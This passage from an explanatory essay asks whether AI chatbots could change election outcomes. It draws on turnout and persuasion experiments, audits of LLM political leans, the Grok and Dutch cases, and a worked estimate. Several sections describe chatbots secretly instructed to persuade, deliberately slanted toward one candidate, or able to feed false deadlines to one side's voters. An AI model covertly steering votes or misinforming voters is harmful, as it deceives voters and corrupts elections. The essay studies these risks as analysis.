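| Subject of the conversation | Late September | Election Day |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined | 5.75% | about 10% |
| Elections or voting specifically | 0.51% | more than 5% |
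| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | not given |

The September figures support the skeptics. Only about one conversation in 10,000, or around 25 in the whole sample, included a request for advice on how to vote. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of data from April and May, also found few requests for advice. Conversations mainly about politics and public records made up about half a percent of the total, about the same share as home furnishing, and only 3% of them ended in advice or a recommendation.

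But a small share of conversations can involve a much larger share of people. On the service built by Velez and colleagues, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms. That was 1,501 conversations among 3,160 people in eight weeks, or nearly one for every two participants, and the period ended more than a month before the election. Participants were paid to chat often, and a few enthusiasts may account for many of those conversations, but 0.5% of conversations still shouldn't be read as 0.5% of voters.

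Interest also rises just before people vote, when persuasion has the least time to fade. The share of Claude conversations about elections or voting was about ten times as high on Election Day as in late September. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that spring primaries raised the share of political conversations by about 20% in the states that held them.

The people who start such conversations may be hard to persuade. Velez and colleagues expect them to be the most politically engaged, with the firmest opinions. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR (*People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote*, 2026) that chatbots may mostly strengthen the way a voter already leans. That would make voters more confident but change few votes.

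This is less reassuring for contests in which voters have no leaning to strengthen. Anthropic reports that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races, ballot measures and other contests that get little attention. Voters also know least about these contests, and in the Massachusetts persuasion experiment about psychedelic drugs, people without a strong view shifted most. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more influence where little other information is available.

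The same NPR article describes Adam Johnson, a voter in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. ChatGPT told him it shouldn't say how to vote, but offered to compare candidates by his criteria. Other chatbots are sometimes more direct. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports on a Democratic voter who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor of Los Angeles. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of city council member Nithya Raman.

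Neither kind of experiment covers voters who ask a chatbot for a recommendation. The covert chatbot added a sentence or two to conversations about something else, and the openly persuasive one argued with people who hadn't asked for its opinion. Voters who ask get a direct answer to a question they haven't settled, which could be more persuasive than either. If the chatbot follows the voter's own goals, as Claude seems to have done in Los Angeles, its answers needn't favor any one side. If someone has instructed it to favor a candidate, its effect on the people who ask could be much larger than the 0.034 standard deviations found in the covert experiment.

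## Getting people to vote, or to stay at home

A chatbot could also swing an election without changing anyone's opinion. Step 3 of the argument is that movement becomes votes. People who already prefer Baker help Baker only if they vote. Suppose another million people could have voted in the toy election but didn't, and 400,000 of them preferred Baker. A reminder that got 1% of those 400,000 to the polls would have given Baker 4,000 more votes and tied the election.

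Switching one person's vote changes the margin as much as getting two more supporters to vote. But supporters only need prompting to vote, and the average effect of campaign contact on whom people vote for in general elections is about zero. Many experiments have found larger effects on turnout.

Reaching only Baker's supporters is difficult. If a reminder goes to everyone and 60% of the extra voters prefer Baker, every 100 of them add 60 votes for Baker and 40 for Adams, a net gain of 20 for Baker. Baker would then need 20,000 extra voters to tie, instead of the 4,000 needed if all of them voted for Baker.

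Turnout is also easier to measure than persuasion. Ballots are secret, but American states record who voted, so researchers can check whether people voted and not only whether they said they would.

### Letters about the neighbors

Before the August 2006 primary in Michigan, Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, randomly divided 180,002 households into five groups. Four groups of about 20,000 households each got one mailing, 11 days before the election, and 99,999 households got none. All four mailings urged people to do their civic duty and vote, but three of them added some social pressure:

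| Mailing | Turnout | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | – |
| Civic duty only | 31.5% | 1.8 |
| Researchers will check whether you vote | 32.2% | 2.5 |
| Who in your household voted in 2004 | 34.5% | 4.8 |
| Who in your household and among your neighbors voted in 2004 | 37.8% | 8.1 |

The last two mailings also said that an updated chart would follow after the election. People who got the last mailing could therefore expect their neighbors to find out whether they had voted.

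At 30 cents apiece, the neighbor mailing cost $1.93 per extra vote, compared with roughly $20 for door-to-door canvassing. The cheapest chatbot in the earlier cost comparison cost $48 per voter persuaded. Switching one vote changes the margin as much as turning out two extra supporters, which would cost $3.86 by mail. The mailing is therefore more than ten times cheaper, provided that the sender can identify supporters.

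An 8-point effect is very unusual. One piece of ordinary mail more commonly raises turnout by less than a point. The Michigan primary also had few important contests, and only 17.7% of registered voters took part, which left many people to mobilize. The tactic also annoys people, and many recipients of the neighbor mailing called the phone number on it to demand that the senders take them off the list.

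In Michigan, the prospect of others finding out whether they had voted made people more likely to vote. A chatbot has no special advantage in creating that pressure. It could text voters their neighbors' voting records, but so could a much simpler program.

### Sixty million reminders

On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American adults a message at the top of their feeds. It encouraged them to vote, linked to information about polling places, and had a button for telling friends "I Voted". It also showed pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked the button. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) compared these people with about 611,000 who saw the message without the pictures and 613,000 who saw no message. The researchers could match 6.3 million users to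 public voting records.

The message with friends' pictures raised turnout by an estimated 0.39 percentage points, while the message without them had an estimated effect of 0.00 points. The first estimate has a standard error of 0.17 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.72 points. An experiment with a few thousand participants would have been far too small to detect an effect of this size.

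Across so many people, this tiny average effect still added about 60,000 votes, assuming the message had no effect on users whose names the researchers couldn't match to a voting record. If it affected all 60 million users equally, it added about 234,000.

Bond and colleagues estimate that another 280,000 people voted because a close friend had seen the message. This estimate is less certain, because each such friend raised a person's probability of voting by an estimated 0.22 percentage points, not far above the 0.17 points that chance alone could easily have produced.

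The experiment was repeated during the 2012 presidential election. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, found a smaller effect, 0.24 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44). They attribute about 90,000 votes to the messages directly and 180,000 to close friends. They had expected a weaker effect because more people vote in presidential elections anyway and campaigns have already contacted many of those who might not.

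Facebook showed its message to nearly everyone, so these votes presumably went to both parties. A company could help one side by showing the reminder only to that side's supporters. Bond and colleagues mention Bush's 537-vote lead in Florida as an example of a close election. If the reminder raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, showing it to about 138,000 Floridians who preferred Gore, and to nobody who preferred Bush, would have erased that lead. The reminder would have contained no argument or false statement, and the people who saw it would have had little reason to suspect anything.

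### An average of zero

Even an effect that averages zero can change the margin. In 2020 a progressive group called Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, tested the program on 2 million voters in five battleground states. The campaign considered these voters persuadable, and they knew little or a moderate amount about politics.

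The ads had no detectable effect on average turnout. But the researchers also used a statistical model to estimate how likely each person was to support Trump, and found that turnout rose by 0.4 points among those leaning toward Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning toward Trump.

Suppose the ads reached a million people on each side, and everyone who voted chose the candidate they leaned toward. Biden would have gained 4,000 votes and Trump would have lost 3,000. Turnout would have risen by only 1,000, or 0.05 points, but the margin would have shifted by 7,000 toward Biden. In the toy election, a shift that large would be more than enough for Baker to win.

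On the same assumptions, each vote added to the margin cost more than $1,200. Even if all 7,000 votes had been in one state, they would have been fewer than Biden's lead in any of the states that decided the 2020 election. The ads may also have changed some people's choice of candidate, but voting records can't show that.

The opposite effects are also uncertain. The standard errors are 0.2 points for Biden leaners and 0.3 for Trump leaners, so the drop among Trump leaners could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a difference between the groups is a little stronger. *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'* gives its t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, as −2.09, just past the conventional significance threshold of about ±1.96. Unan (2024), in *Null effects of social media ads on voter registration*, notes that most experiments with digital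 ads have found no effect on turnout.

### What many contacts add up to

In *Aggregate Effects of Large-Scale Campaigns on Voter Turnout*, Enos and Fowler (2015) tried to measure the effect of a whole presidential campaign rather than a single letter or ad. They used television markets that cross state borders. People on both sides of the border see the same ads, but if only one of the states is competitive, campaigns knock on far more doors there. Enos and Fowler estimate that the 2012 campaigns raised turnout in the most heavily targeted states by 7 to 8 points. An earlier draft put the effect at more than 10 points among targeted groups.

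This wasn't a randomized experiment, and people in a swing state may vote partly because they know their state matters. The estimate also combines both parties' efforts, so it doesn't show which party gained. Still, it suggests that many contacts together can have a far larger effect than one.

If so, AI might affect turnout mainly by making contact cheap, even if each message is no better than a volunteer's. But campaigns already contact swing-state voters often, so the extra messages would go to the places with the fewest people left to mobilize.

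### Getting people to act

The best evidence that AI can move people to act comes from the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. In September 2025 and March 2026, they recruited 14,779 adults in the UK, some of whom took part in both studies. Each person rated a real petition on a subject such as nuclear war, child poverty or the protection of trees. Most then chatted for about seven minutes with a leading AI model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling.

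Afterwards, participants could sign the petition by entering their name and email address. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

In the first study, people also gave an average of £0.08 more of their bonus to the organization behind the petition. They could redirect money raised during the study to a different charity, and the share who left it with the organization was 11.3 percentage points higher.

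Opinions changed much less than behavior. In the second study, support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, even though almost 20 more people in every 100 signed. Many of the extra signatures probably came from people who already agreed. A further analysis supports this. The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, and increased signing mostly among those who had.

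The researchers also compared each version's effect on opinions with its effect on signatures. A correlation of 1 would mean the two effects had a perfect linear relationship, rising together, and a correlation of 0 would mean they had no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first study, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

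These correlations are weak evidence because they rest on so few data points. A correlation would have to exceed about 0.5 with 15 data points, or about 0.7 with eight, to be distinguishable from chance. A moderate link between changing minds and prompting action could therefore have gone undetected.

Giving people facts about the issue changed opinions more than any other strategy but produced the smallest increase in signatures, 16.2 points. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act increased signatures by 21.2 points, and a chatbot that could combine all the strategies increased them by 23.7. The choice of strategy mattered less than whether the conversation happened, because even the weakest strategy worked well.

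The large changes in attitude found in other experiments may therefore produce few votes. But those experiments would also miss the effect of a chatbot that got thousands of supporters to vote without changing anyone's mind.

### Why a petition is not a ballot

Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could sign on the device they were already using, but voters may have to register, find their identification and travel to a polling place. Election Day may also be weeks away, and nobody knows how long AI's effect on behavior lasts.

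The petition and an election also differ in how many willing people have yet to act. Most participants had probably never seen the petition before, so even its strongest supporters hadn't had a chance to sign. By Election Day, nearly everyone has heard about a major election, and most enthusiastic supporters vote without help, so a chatbot that urges them to vote adds no votes. People who still don't vote have often ignored several reminders.

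A 19.7-point effect on turnout would be more than twice the effect of the neighbor mailing, which Gerber and colleagues describe as larger than any mail effect in earlier randomized experiments. A short chat is very unlikely to achieve that in a real election, especially since participants in the petition experiments were paid to have the conversation.

No published field trial appears to have used official voting records to test whether talking with a modern AI chatbot affects whether people vote. The closest study, *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?* (Mann, 2020), predates today's language models. It examined Resistbot, a chatbot that helped people write to their representatives. In a 2019 election, sending its users a reminder to vote with polling locations and hours raised their turnout by 1.8 percentage points. Those people had already chosen to use a political chatbot,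 so they were probably easier to mobilize than most.

Other studies report effects on intentions or attitudes rather than on voting itself. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment in which 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas used an AI voter guide or their usual sources. The guide increased their intention to vote, but the page does not report whether they voted. Lin and colleagues only asked people how likely they were to vote. Velez and colleagues recruited participants from voter files, but the political effects they report are on attitudes.

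A proper trial would be fairly easy to run. A campaign could randomly choose which of 100,000 supporters get messages from a chatbot, wait for the state to update its records of who voted, and compare turnout in the two groups. A trial that large could detect an effect like Resistbot's, and it would cost far less than measuring changes in opinion.

### Campaign texts from chatbots

A growing number of campaigns didn't wait for such a trial and used chatbots to text voters before the midterms, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who described himself as "personally pretty against AI". The chatbots use campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about, and some try to change voters' minds.

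NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people in the business expect AI to revolutionize campaign texting, while others think political texts are limited and annoying, with or without AI.

Ordinary text messages provide a benchmark. *Who is Mobilized to Vote by Short Text Messages?* (2024) describes a nationwide experiment in Finland in which reminders raised turnout among people aged 18 to 29 by about 0.9 points. Baker needed 4,001 more votes. Texting 300,000 supporters would gain Baker's campaign 2,700 votes if the effect were the same as in Finland, or 5,400 if it matched Resistbot's 1.8 points.

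But campaigns can already send ordinary reminders, so AI's effect on turnout is only what a conversation adds to them. It might raise turnout further by answering a voter's questions or helping them plan a trip to the polls. The chatbot could also help campaigns choose whom to remind. If a voter tells it that they prefer Adams, Baker's campaign can leave them off its Election Day reminder list.

Voters may hold the use of AI against a campaign. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they considered important. The contact came from either a person or an AI chatbot, and was meant either to inform or to persuade.

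In both countries, people found outreach by AI less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy. They also expected less good to come of it, trusted the organization behind it less and were more inclined to avoid future contact from campaigns. Reactions to outreach that openly aimed to persuade were similarly negative. But people were not clearly less willing to take part in a conversation when it was with an AI.

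Using AI may therefore hurt a campaign mostly by damaging its reputation and leading voters to ignore its later contacts. But the participants judged a description that told them they would be dealing with an AI. NPR reports that companies train the bots to sound like the candidates, so real voters may not realize they are dealing with an AI. The study also didn't measure whether people who disliked the idea became less likely to vote.

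### Wrong answers about how to vote

A chatbot can also accidentally keep people from voting. Before the 2026 midterms, researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven AI services. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the October answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

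Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic told NPR that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the ordinary website, as McQue reports.

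*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes another study, in which nearly a third of answers were incomplete or outdated. An incomplete answer may do no harm if it sends the voter to a reliable source. But the States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 answers from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that AI services pointed to the state's official election website less than half the time. OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT would show voting information from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organization.

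These errors could keep many people from voting without changing who wins. Suppose 100,000 voters in the toy election each ask a chatbot one question about how to vote, and 5.9% get a misleading answer. If one in ten of those 5,900 people then fails to vote, 590 fewer people vote. If 55% of them would have chosen Adams and 45% Baker, Adams's lead shrinks by only 59 votes. That could decide a seat in the New Hampshire House, but hardly ever a statewide race. The effect would be smaller still if some of those voters would have found equally bad information without the chatbot.

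Deliberate errors could have a much larger effect, because they could all hurt the same candidate. If a chatbot gave a false deadline to 50,000 Adams supporters and one in ten missed the election as a result, Adams would lose 5,000 votes and Baker would win. Nothing suggests that the errors in 2026 were deliberate. A false deadline is easier to prove than a slanted argument, but testers would discover it only if the chatbot classified them as Adams supporters.

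## Whether opposing influences cancel

Both sides in an election try to persuade voters, and each side offsets much of the other's gains. The net effect is the shift that remains after subtracting the opposing influences. Step 4 of the argument is that this net effect favors one side.

Suppose Adams's and Baker's campaigns each run a chatbot, and each chatbot moves 1% of the million voters. Baker gains 10,000 voters and loses 10,000, so the net effect is zero. Now suppose the chatbots still move 20,000 voters between them, but 60% of those go to Baker. Baker gains 12,000 and loses 8,000, a net gain of 4,000:

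net effect = 2% × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4% of voters

Although four-fifths of the movement has canceled out, the remainder is enough to turn a 4,000-vote lead for Adams into a 4,000-vote win for Baker. In a toss-up with a forecast error of 4 points, the same remainder would raise Baker's chance of winning by about 8 percentage points.

Even when the two chatbots' effects cancel exactly, neither campaign can safely give up its own. With both running, Adams wins by 4,000 votes, the same margin as with neither. If only Baker's campaign had one, Baker would win by 16,000, so Adams's chatbot is decisive.

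Opposing influences also have to cancel within the states that decide the election. If Baker's chatbot wins 10,000 voters in one state and Adams's chatbot wins 10,000 in another, the national totals stay the same, but the result in both states may change.

### What an imbalance in advertising achieves

Television advertising provides the best evidence on unequal persuasion. American stations broadcast to fixed groups of counties, called media markets, and campaigns usually buy ads for a whole market. Neighboring counties in the same state but in different markets can therefore get very different numbers of ads, for reasons that have little to do with their own voters.

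*Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) compared such neighbors in the 2004, 2008 and 2012 presidential elections. Where the average person saw about 22 more ads for one candidate than for the other, that candidate's margin was about half a percentage point better. The total number of ads had almost no effect on turnout.

In the last 60 days before the 2008 election, the average adult saw about 45 ads for Barack Obama and almost 30 for John McCain, a 60–40 imbalance. Spenkuch and Toniatti estimate that the ads affected about 2.2 million voting decisions. But if Obama had advertised only as much as McCain, his lead would have shrunk by just over half a million votes, or about 0.4 points. He won by more than 7 points, so the imbalance didn't change the outcome.

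Unequal advertising may have mattered in Florida in 2000. Spenkuch says in an interview with Pavlus for *To Rally Your Base, Buy Air Time* that Bush ran twice as many ads there as Gore, and that equal advertising would have cost Bush about 2% of the vote relative to Gore. That estimate comes from an early version of the research and looks high. At the published rate, a 2-point shift would require a lead of almost 90 ads per person. But Bush won by only 0.009 points, and at the same rate a lead of one ad per person would produce a larger shift, 0.02 points.

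Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, extended the comparison to more than 4,500 races from 2000 to 2018. They counted broadcasts in the last two months of each campaign, not how many people saw them:

| Office | Democratic ads in the average county | Republican ads in the average county | Gain in vote share from a 100-ad lead, in points |
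|---|---|---|---|
| President | 1,579 | 1,171 | 0.02–0.03 |
| US Senate | 1,758 | 1,637 | 0.04–0.06 |
| Governor | 1,779 | 1,788 | 0.06–0.09 |
| US House | 449 | 375 | 0.08–0.09 |
| State attorney general | 305 | 296 | 0.19–0.26 |
| State treasurer | 88 | 79 | 0.34–0.35 |

The second and third columns show how closely the parties matched on average. In races for governor, they were almost exactly even. In presidential races, the Democrats led by about 400 ads, which would have added roughly 0.1 points to their vote share, or 0.2 points to the margin.

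Imbalances in particular places can be much larger than these averages. In races for governor, the standard deviation of the ad lead across counties was about 1,200 ads. A lead of that size raises a candidate's vote share by 0.7 to 1.1 points and the margin by 1.3 to 2.1 points. Sides and colleagues estimate that outspending an opponent by $2 million on ads in a Senate race would gain a candidate about 10,000 votes, enough to have changed the winner of several recent races.

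The last column shows that the same lead has a far larger effect in obscure contests, where voters know little about the candidates. Those are also the contests where people most often ask Claude for help deciding, so influence from AI that nothing counters would probably have its largest effect there too.

The two studies disagree about how ads work. Spenkuch and Toniatti think ads mostly change which party's supporters turn out. Sides and colleagues think ads mostly change minds, because they found little sign of the effect that new voters would have had on other races on the ballot. Either way, an imbalance in advertising moves votes, and the side with fewer ads can remove it by buying more.

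### When only one side has the better tool

Two campaigns with equal budgets can have unequal effects. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 617 video ads that 51 campaigns had tested with the company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. More than 500,000 people watched one of the ads or an unrelated public service video, then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate.

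The standard deviation of the ads' effects was about half their average, so ads 50% more persuasive than average were common. If one campaign runs such an ad and its opponent spends the same amount on an average one, the first campaign's ad accounts for 60% of their combined persuasive effect.

Campaigns can't easily tell in advance which ads will work best. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether negative, factual, emotional and many other kinds of ads worked better, and found that the answers changed from one election to the next, so a campaign that wants the best ad has to test several.

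In a simulation to estimate what ad testing is worth, a Senate campaign pays $200 per vote for untested ads, so a budget of $5 million would gain it 25,000 votes. Spending the best share of that budget on tests, a little over a tenth, would gain it 15,197 more. Against an opponent with the same budget that didn't test, those extra votes would be the campaign's net gain from testing. The net gain would return to zero if the opponent started testing too.

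The gains from testing don't cancel out when budgets differ, though. A campaign with $1 million gains only 1,581 votes from testing, on top of the 5,000 that untested ads would bring. A campaign with $5 million gains 20,000 more votes than one with $1 million if neither tests, and about 33,600 more if both do.

These simulations assume that the differences between ads' effects shrink in the same proportion as the average effect when people see the ads on television instead of in a survey. Nobody has tested this assumption. All the ads also supported Democrats or attacked Republicans, so the data don't show whether one party was ahead in testing ads.

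A persuasive chatbot would probably follow the same pattern. A campaign with a much better chatbot than its rival's has an advantage until the rival catches up. That may not take long, since Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model as persuasive as a leading company's. But a two-month advantage is long enough if it comes right before an election.

An AI-generated ad usually replaces another ad, so it changes the balance of persuasion only if it is cheaper or more persuasive than the ad it replaces. Republicans' 90% share of the spending on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms therefore doesn't mean that they did 90% of the persuading.

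### A source that both sides use

A popular chatbot differs from a campaign because supporters of both candidates use it. If its answers favor Baker, they push all of these users toward Baker, and Adams's campaign may not know there is anything to counter.

People may also be less guarded with a source they use every day than with an ad. Spenkuch and Toniatti compare persuasion rates, the percentage of people not already on a message's side who change their behavior because of it. They estimate a rate of 1.1% for all of a Democratic presidential candidate's ads combined and 0.4% for a Republican's. The rate for Fox News was 11.6%. They find the gap unsurprising because a viewer can watch a news channel all year, and news is usually less obviously one-sided than a campaign ad. People can also use a chatbot all year, and its answers are usually less obviously one-sided than a campaign ad.

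Competition between AI companies would cancel a political lean only if their chatbots leaned in different directions. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) audited 43 models, partly by asking them 46 policy questions from a large survey of American voters. Every model they compared with the voters fell on the Democratic side of the scale, including the Grok models from Elon Musk's company xAI, which were the most conservative on average.

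Similar training methods may be part of the reason that different companies' models lean the same way politically. In three families of models, the versions trained only on general text were mostly near the political center. After post-training, all three families were close to people who call themselves strong Democrats.

The size of these leans, and even how the models rank, depends on how they are measured. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most liberal models when the researchers prompted it to answer as a voter, but among the most conservative when they prompted it to vote on bills as a member of Congress. A model's answers to a questionnaire may therefore not reliably predict how it will respond to someone who asks about a candidate.

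### Whether users follow the lean

Deliberately slanted chatbots do sway people's decisions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans use a version of GPT-3.5 that was secretly liberal, secretly conservative or neutral. In one task, participants divided a city's spare money among four services, showed the chatbot their plan and then revised it. Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal chatbot raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

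Opinions on obscure subjects, such as a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve, also mostly moved toward the chatbot's slant. But few people have firm views on those subjects or on an imaginary city's budget, so a slant would probably have less effect on someone's vote than it had on opinions in this experiment.

It is less clear whether a chatbot has any effect when nobody has told it to persuade. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, recruited 935 registered voters while Joe Biden was still running against Trump. Most of them discussed the two candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers hadn't told the models to favor either candidate, but all three spoke better of Biden. His lead among these participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points.

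That before-and-after change overstates how far people moved, because a participant who had split their support equally counted as a new Biden voter after any shift toward him. Compared with a control group that wrote about politics without AI, the models raised Biden's share of people's support by only 1.5 to 2.3 points out of 100.

Aldahoul and colleagues got a different result when they had voters discuss a policy issue with a model. Models told to argue for one side moved people over 10 points more than models without such instructions. The models without instructions had no detectable effect, and the researchers could rule out any effect that reached the minimum size they had set in advance as meaningful.

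The two experiments aren't directly comparable, since one was about candidates and the other about policies. But together they suggest that the unintended lean of an ordinary chatbot has a small effect at most, and that a deliberate slant is much more dangerous. However, an effect too small to count as meaningful in an experiment can still be large enough to decide a close election.

### Two slants in real use

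A company, or one person inside it, can quickly give a chatbot a slant. On May 14, 2025, Grok began telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about unrelated topics such as baseball. Elon Musk, who owned both X and Grok's developer, xAI, had often made similar claims. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission. It promised to publish those instructions and monitor Grok around the clock.

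No campaign could have changed what so many people heard in a single morning. But the episode also shows how a crude slant can fail, because users noticed it within hours and mocked it. The covert chatbot that argued about basic income was harder to notice, but it had much less effect than open argument.

The Dutch data protection authority found a less visible slant in October 2025, shortly before a parliamentary election. It gave four chatbots the views of imaginary voters, each matched to a particular party's positions, and asked which party each voter should choose. The first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases overall, and in more than 80% for one chatbot. The chatbots almost never recommended some other parties, such as the Christian Democrats, even to voters whose views matched the party's positions exactly. The authority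 attributed the slant to the way chatbots work and didn't accuse anyone of steering them on purpose.

The errors pulled left-leaning voters to one party and right-leaning voters to another, which disadvantaged parties nearer the center. An audit that measured only left against right could have missed this, because the errors canceled between the two sides.

The election was close enough for this to matter. The centrist party D66 finished ahead of the PVV by about 30,000 votes, or 0.3 points, and the largest party usually gets the first chance to form a government. The result shows no sign that many voters followed the chatbots. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA both lost seats and together took less than 30% of the vote, while the Christian Democrats more than tripled their seats. The advice may still have moved some votes, because the result doesn't show how the parties would have done without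 it.

### What could limit a shared slant

Rival chatbots are the most obvious protection. If 60% of users have a chatbot that leans toward Baker and 40% have one that leans equally toward Adams, four-fifths of the movement cancels, as it does between unequal campaigns. If both chatbots lean toward Baker, none of it cancels. The audit by Aldahoul and colleagues suggests that unintended leans mostly favor the same side. But a company that secretly slants its chatbot toward one candidate has no reason to expect its competitors to favor the same one.

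Outside audits can find a persistent slant, as the Dutch test did. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) also mentions a US plan to make companies that sell AI to the federal government measure its political bias. But auditors have to ask the right questions, and a general test of political views wouldn't reveal a slant in one race for state treasurer. Yearly audits would also be too slow to respond to changes like the one to Grok's instructions, which happened overnight.

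People should be harder to persuade once they know about a slant. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested this by having ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favored the party they opposed. Some of them also read about the politics of OpenAI's Sam Altman and saw a photo of him with a politician from that party. The researchers could do this truthfully for both parties because Altman had given $200,000 to help reelect Biden and $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

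The stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. People who saw the warning wrote more and argued back more. A vaguer warning that AI can be biased, without saying in which direction, made no detectable difference.

Fisher and colleagues, by contrast, found that participants who noticed their chatbot's slant were swayed about as much as those who didn't. But their experiment was much smaller, and people who notice a slant may differ in other ways from people who don't. DiGiuseppe and Robison assigned the warnings at random, so their result is the better guide. Even their stronger warning reduced the effect by only 28%. If a slanted chatbot would have switched 10,000 voters from Adams to Baker, and all of them had seen that warning, 7,200 would still have switched, more than the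 2,001 Baker needs.

Users can also stop using a chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the stronger warning made people less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. They also describe a "QuitGPT" movement among left-wing organizers angry about AI companies' political donations. Users of the covert chatbot were also less willing to keep using it.

But the people who leave may be the ones the chatbot wasn't persuading. In Potter and colleagues' experiment, 32 people who had kept or increased their support for Trump thought less of AI afterwards, compared with only two of the 58 whose support for him had fallen. If this happened on a larger scale, a chatbot that leaned toward Baker could lose many of Adams's firmest supporters and still have nearly the same effect on the vote.

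## A worked estimate from conversation to election result

Multiplying the steps of the argument together gives an estimate of what AI persuasion could do to a particular election:

shift in vote share = share of voters reached × effect on their votes × persistence × net one-sidedness

Persistence is the fraction of the effect that remains when people vote. Net one-sidedness is the fraction that remains after movement in opposite directions cancels out. It is 1 if only one side persuades anyone and 0.2 if the movement splits 60–40. The margin changes by twice the shift, and the forecast is used to convert that change into a chance of winning. As in the earlier examples, the forecast error has a standard deviation of 4 points in the margin.

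### A chatbot that quietly favors Baker

Suppose 20% of voters use a chatbot whose owner has told it to say something favorable about Baker wherever that fits the conversation. Nobody has measured the effect of this in a real election. The closest measurement comes from Velez and colleagues, who found a 1-point shift on an imaginary ballot after eight weeks of covert argument about basic income.

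| Input or result | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of voters reached | 20% | assumption |
| Effect on their votes | 1 point | field experiment |
| Persistence | 1 | assumption: the steering continues until the election |
| Net one-sidedness | 1 | assumption: no rival chatbot favors Adams |
| Shift in vote share | 0.2 points | 20% × 1 |
| Shift in margin | 0.4 points | doubled |
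| Gain in Baker's chance of winning a toss-up | 4.0 points | forecast error of 4 points |
| Gain if Baker is 8 points behind | 0.6 points | same |

The 20% includes users who never see Baker mentioned. The 1-point effect is an intention-to-treat estimate, so it already averages in people who saw no mention of the topic. Multiplying it by the 60% who saw basic income mentioned would adjust for those people twice.

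The estimate also includes some forgetting, because the researchers measured opinions at the end of the eight weeks. People would forget more if the owner had to stop early, for example because journalists had noticed. In the test where the same service covertly praised social media, about 36% of the first measured effect remained five weeks later. If the same share remained here, stopping five weeks before the election would cut the gain from 4.0 points to about 1.4.

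The effect's 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. In a toss-up, an effect at the low end would lower Baker's chance of winning from 50% to 44%, and one at the high end would raise it to 64%. The data are therefore consistent with the chatbot slightly hurting the candidate it favors or making that candidate the likely winner.

The imaginary ballot is noisy because it uses only one question. The researchers' three-question index is more precise. Its result, converted to the ballot scale, is about 2 points, which gives a gain of 8 points in a toss-up, with an interval from about 0 to 16. A backfire therefore looks unlikely, but the conversion is an assumption.

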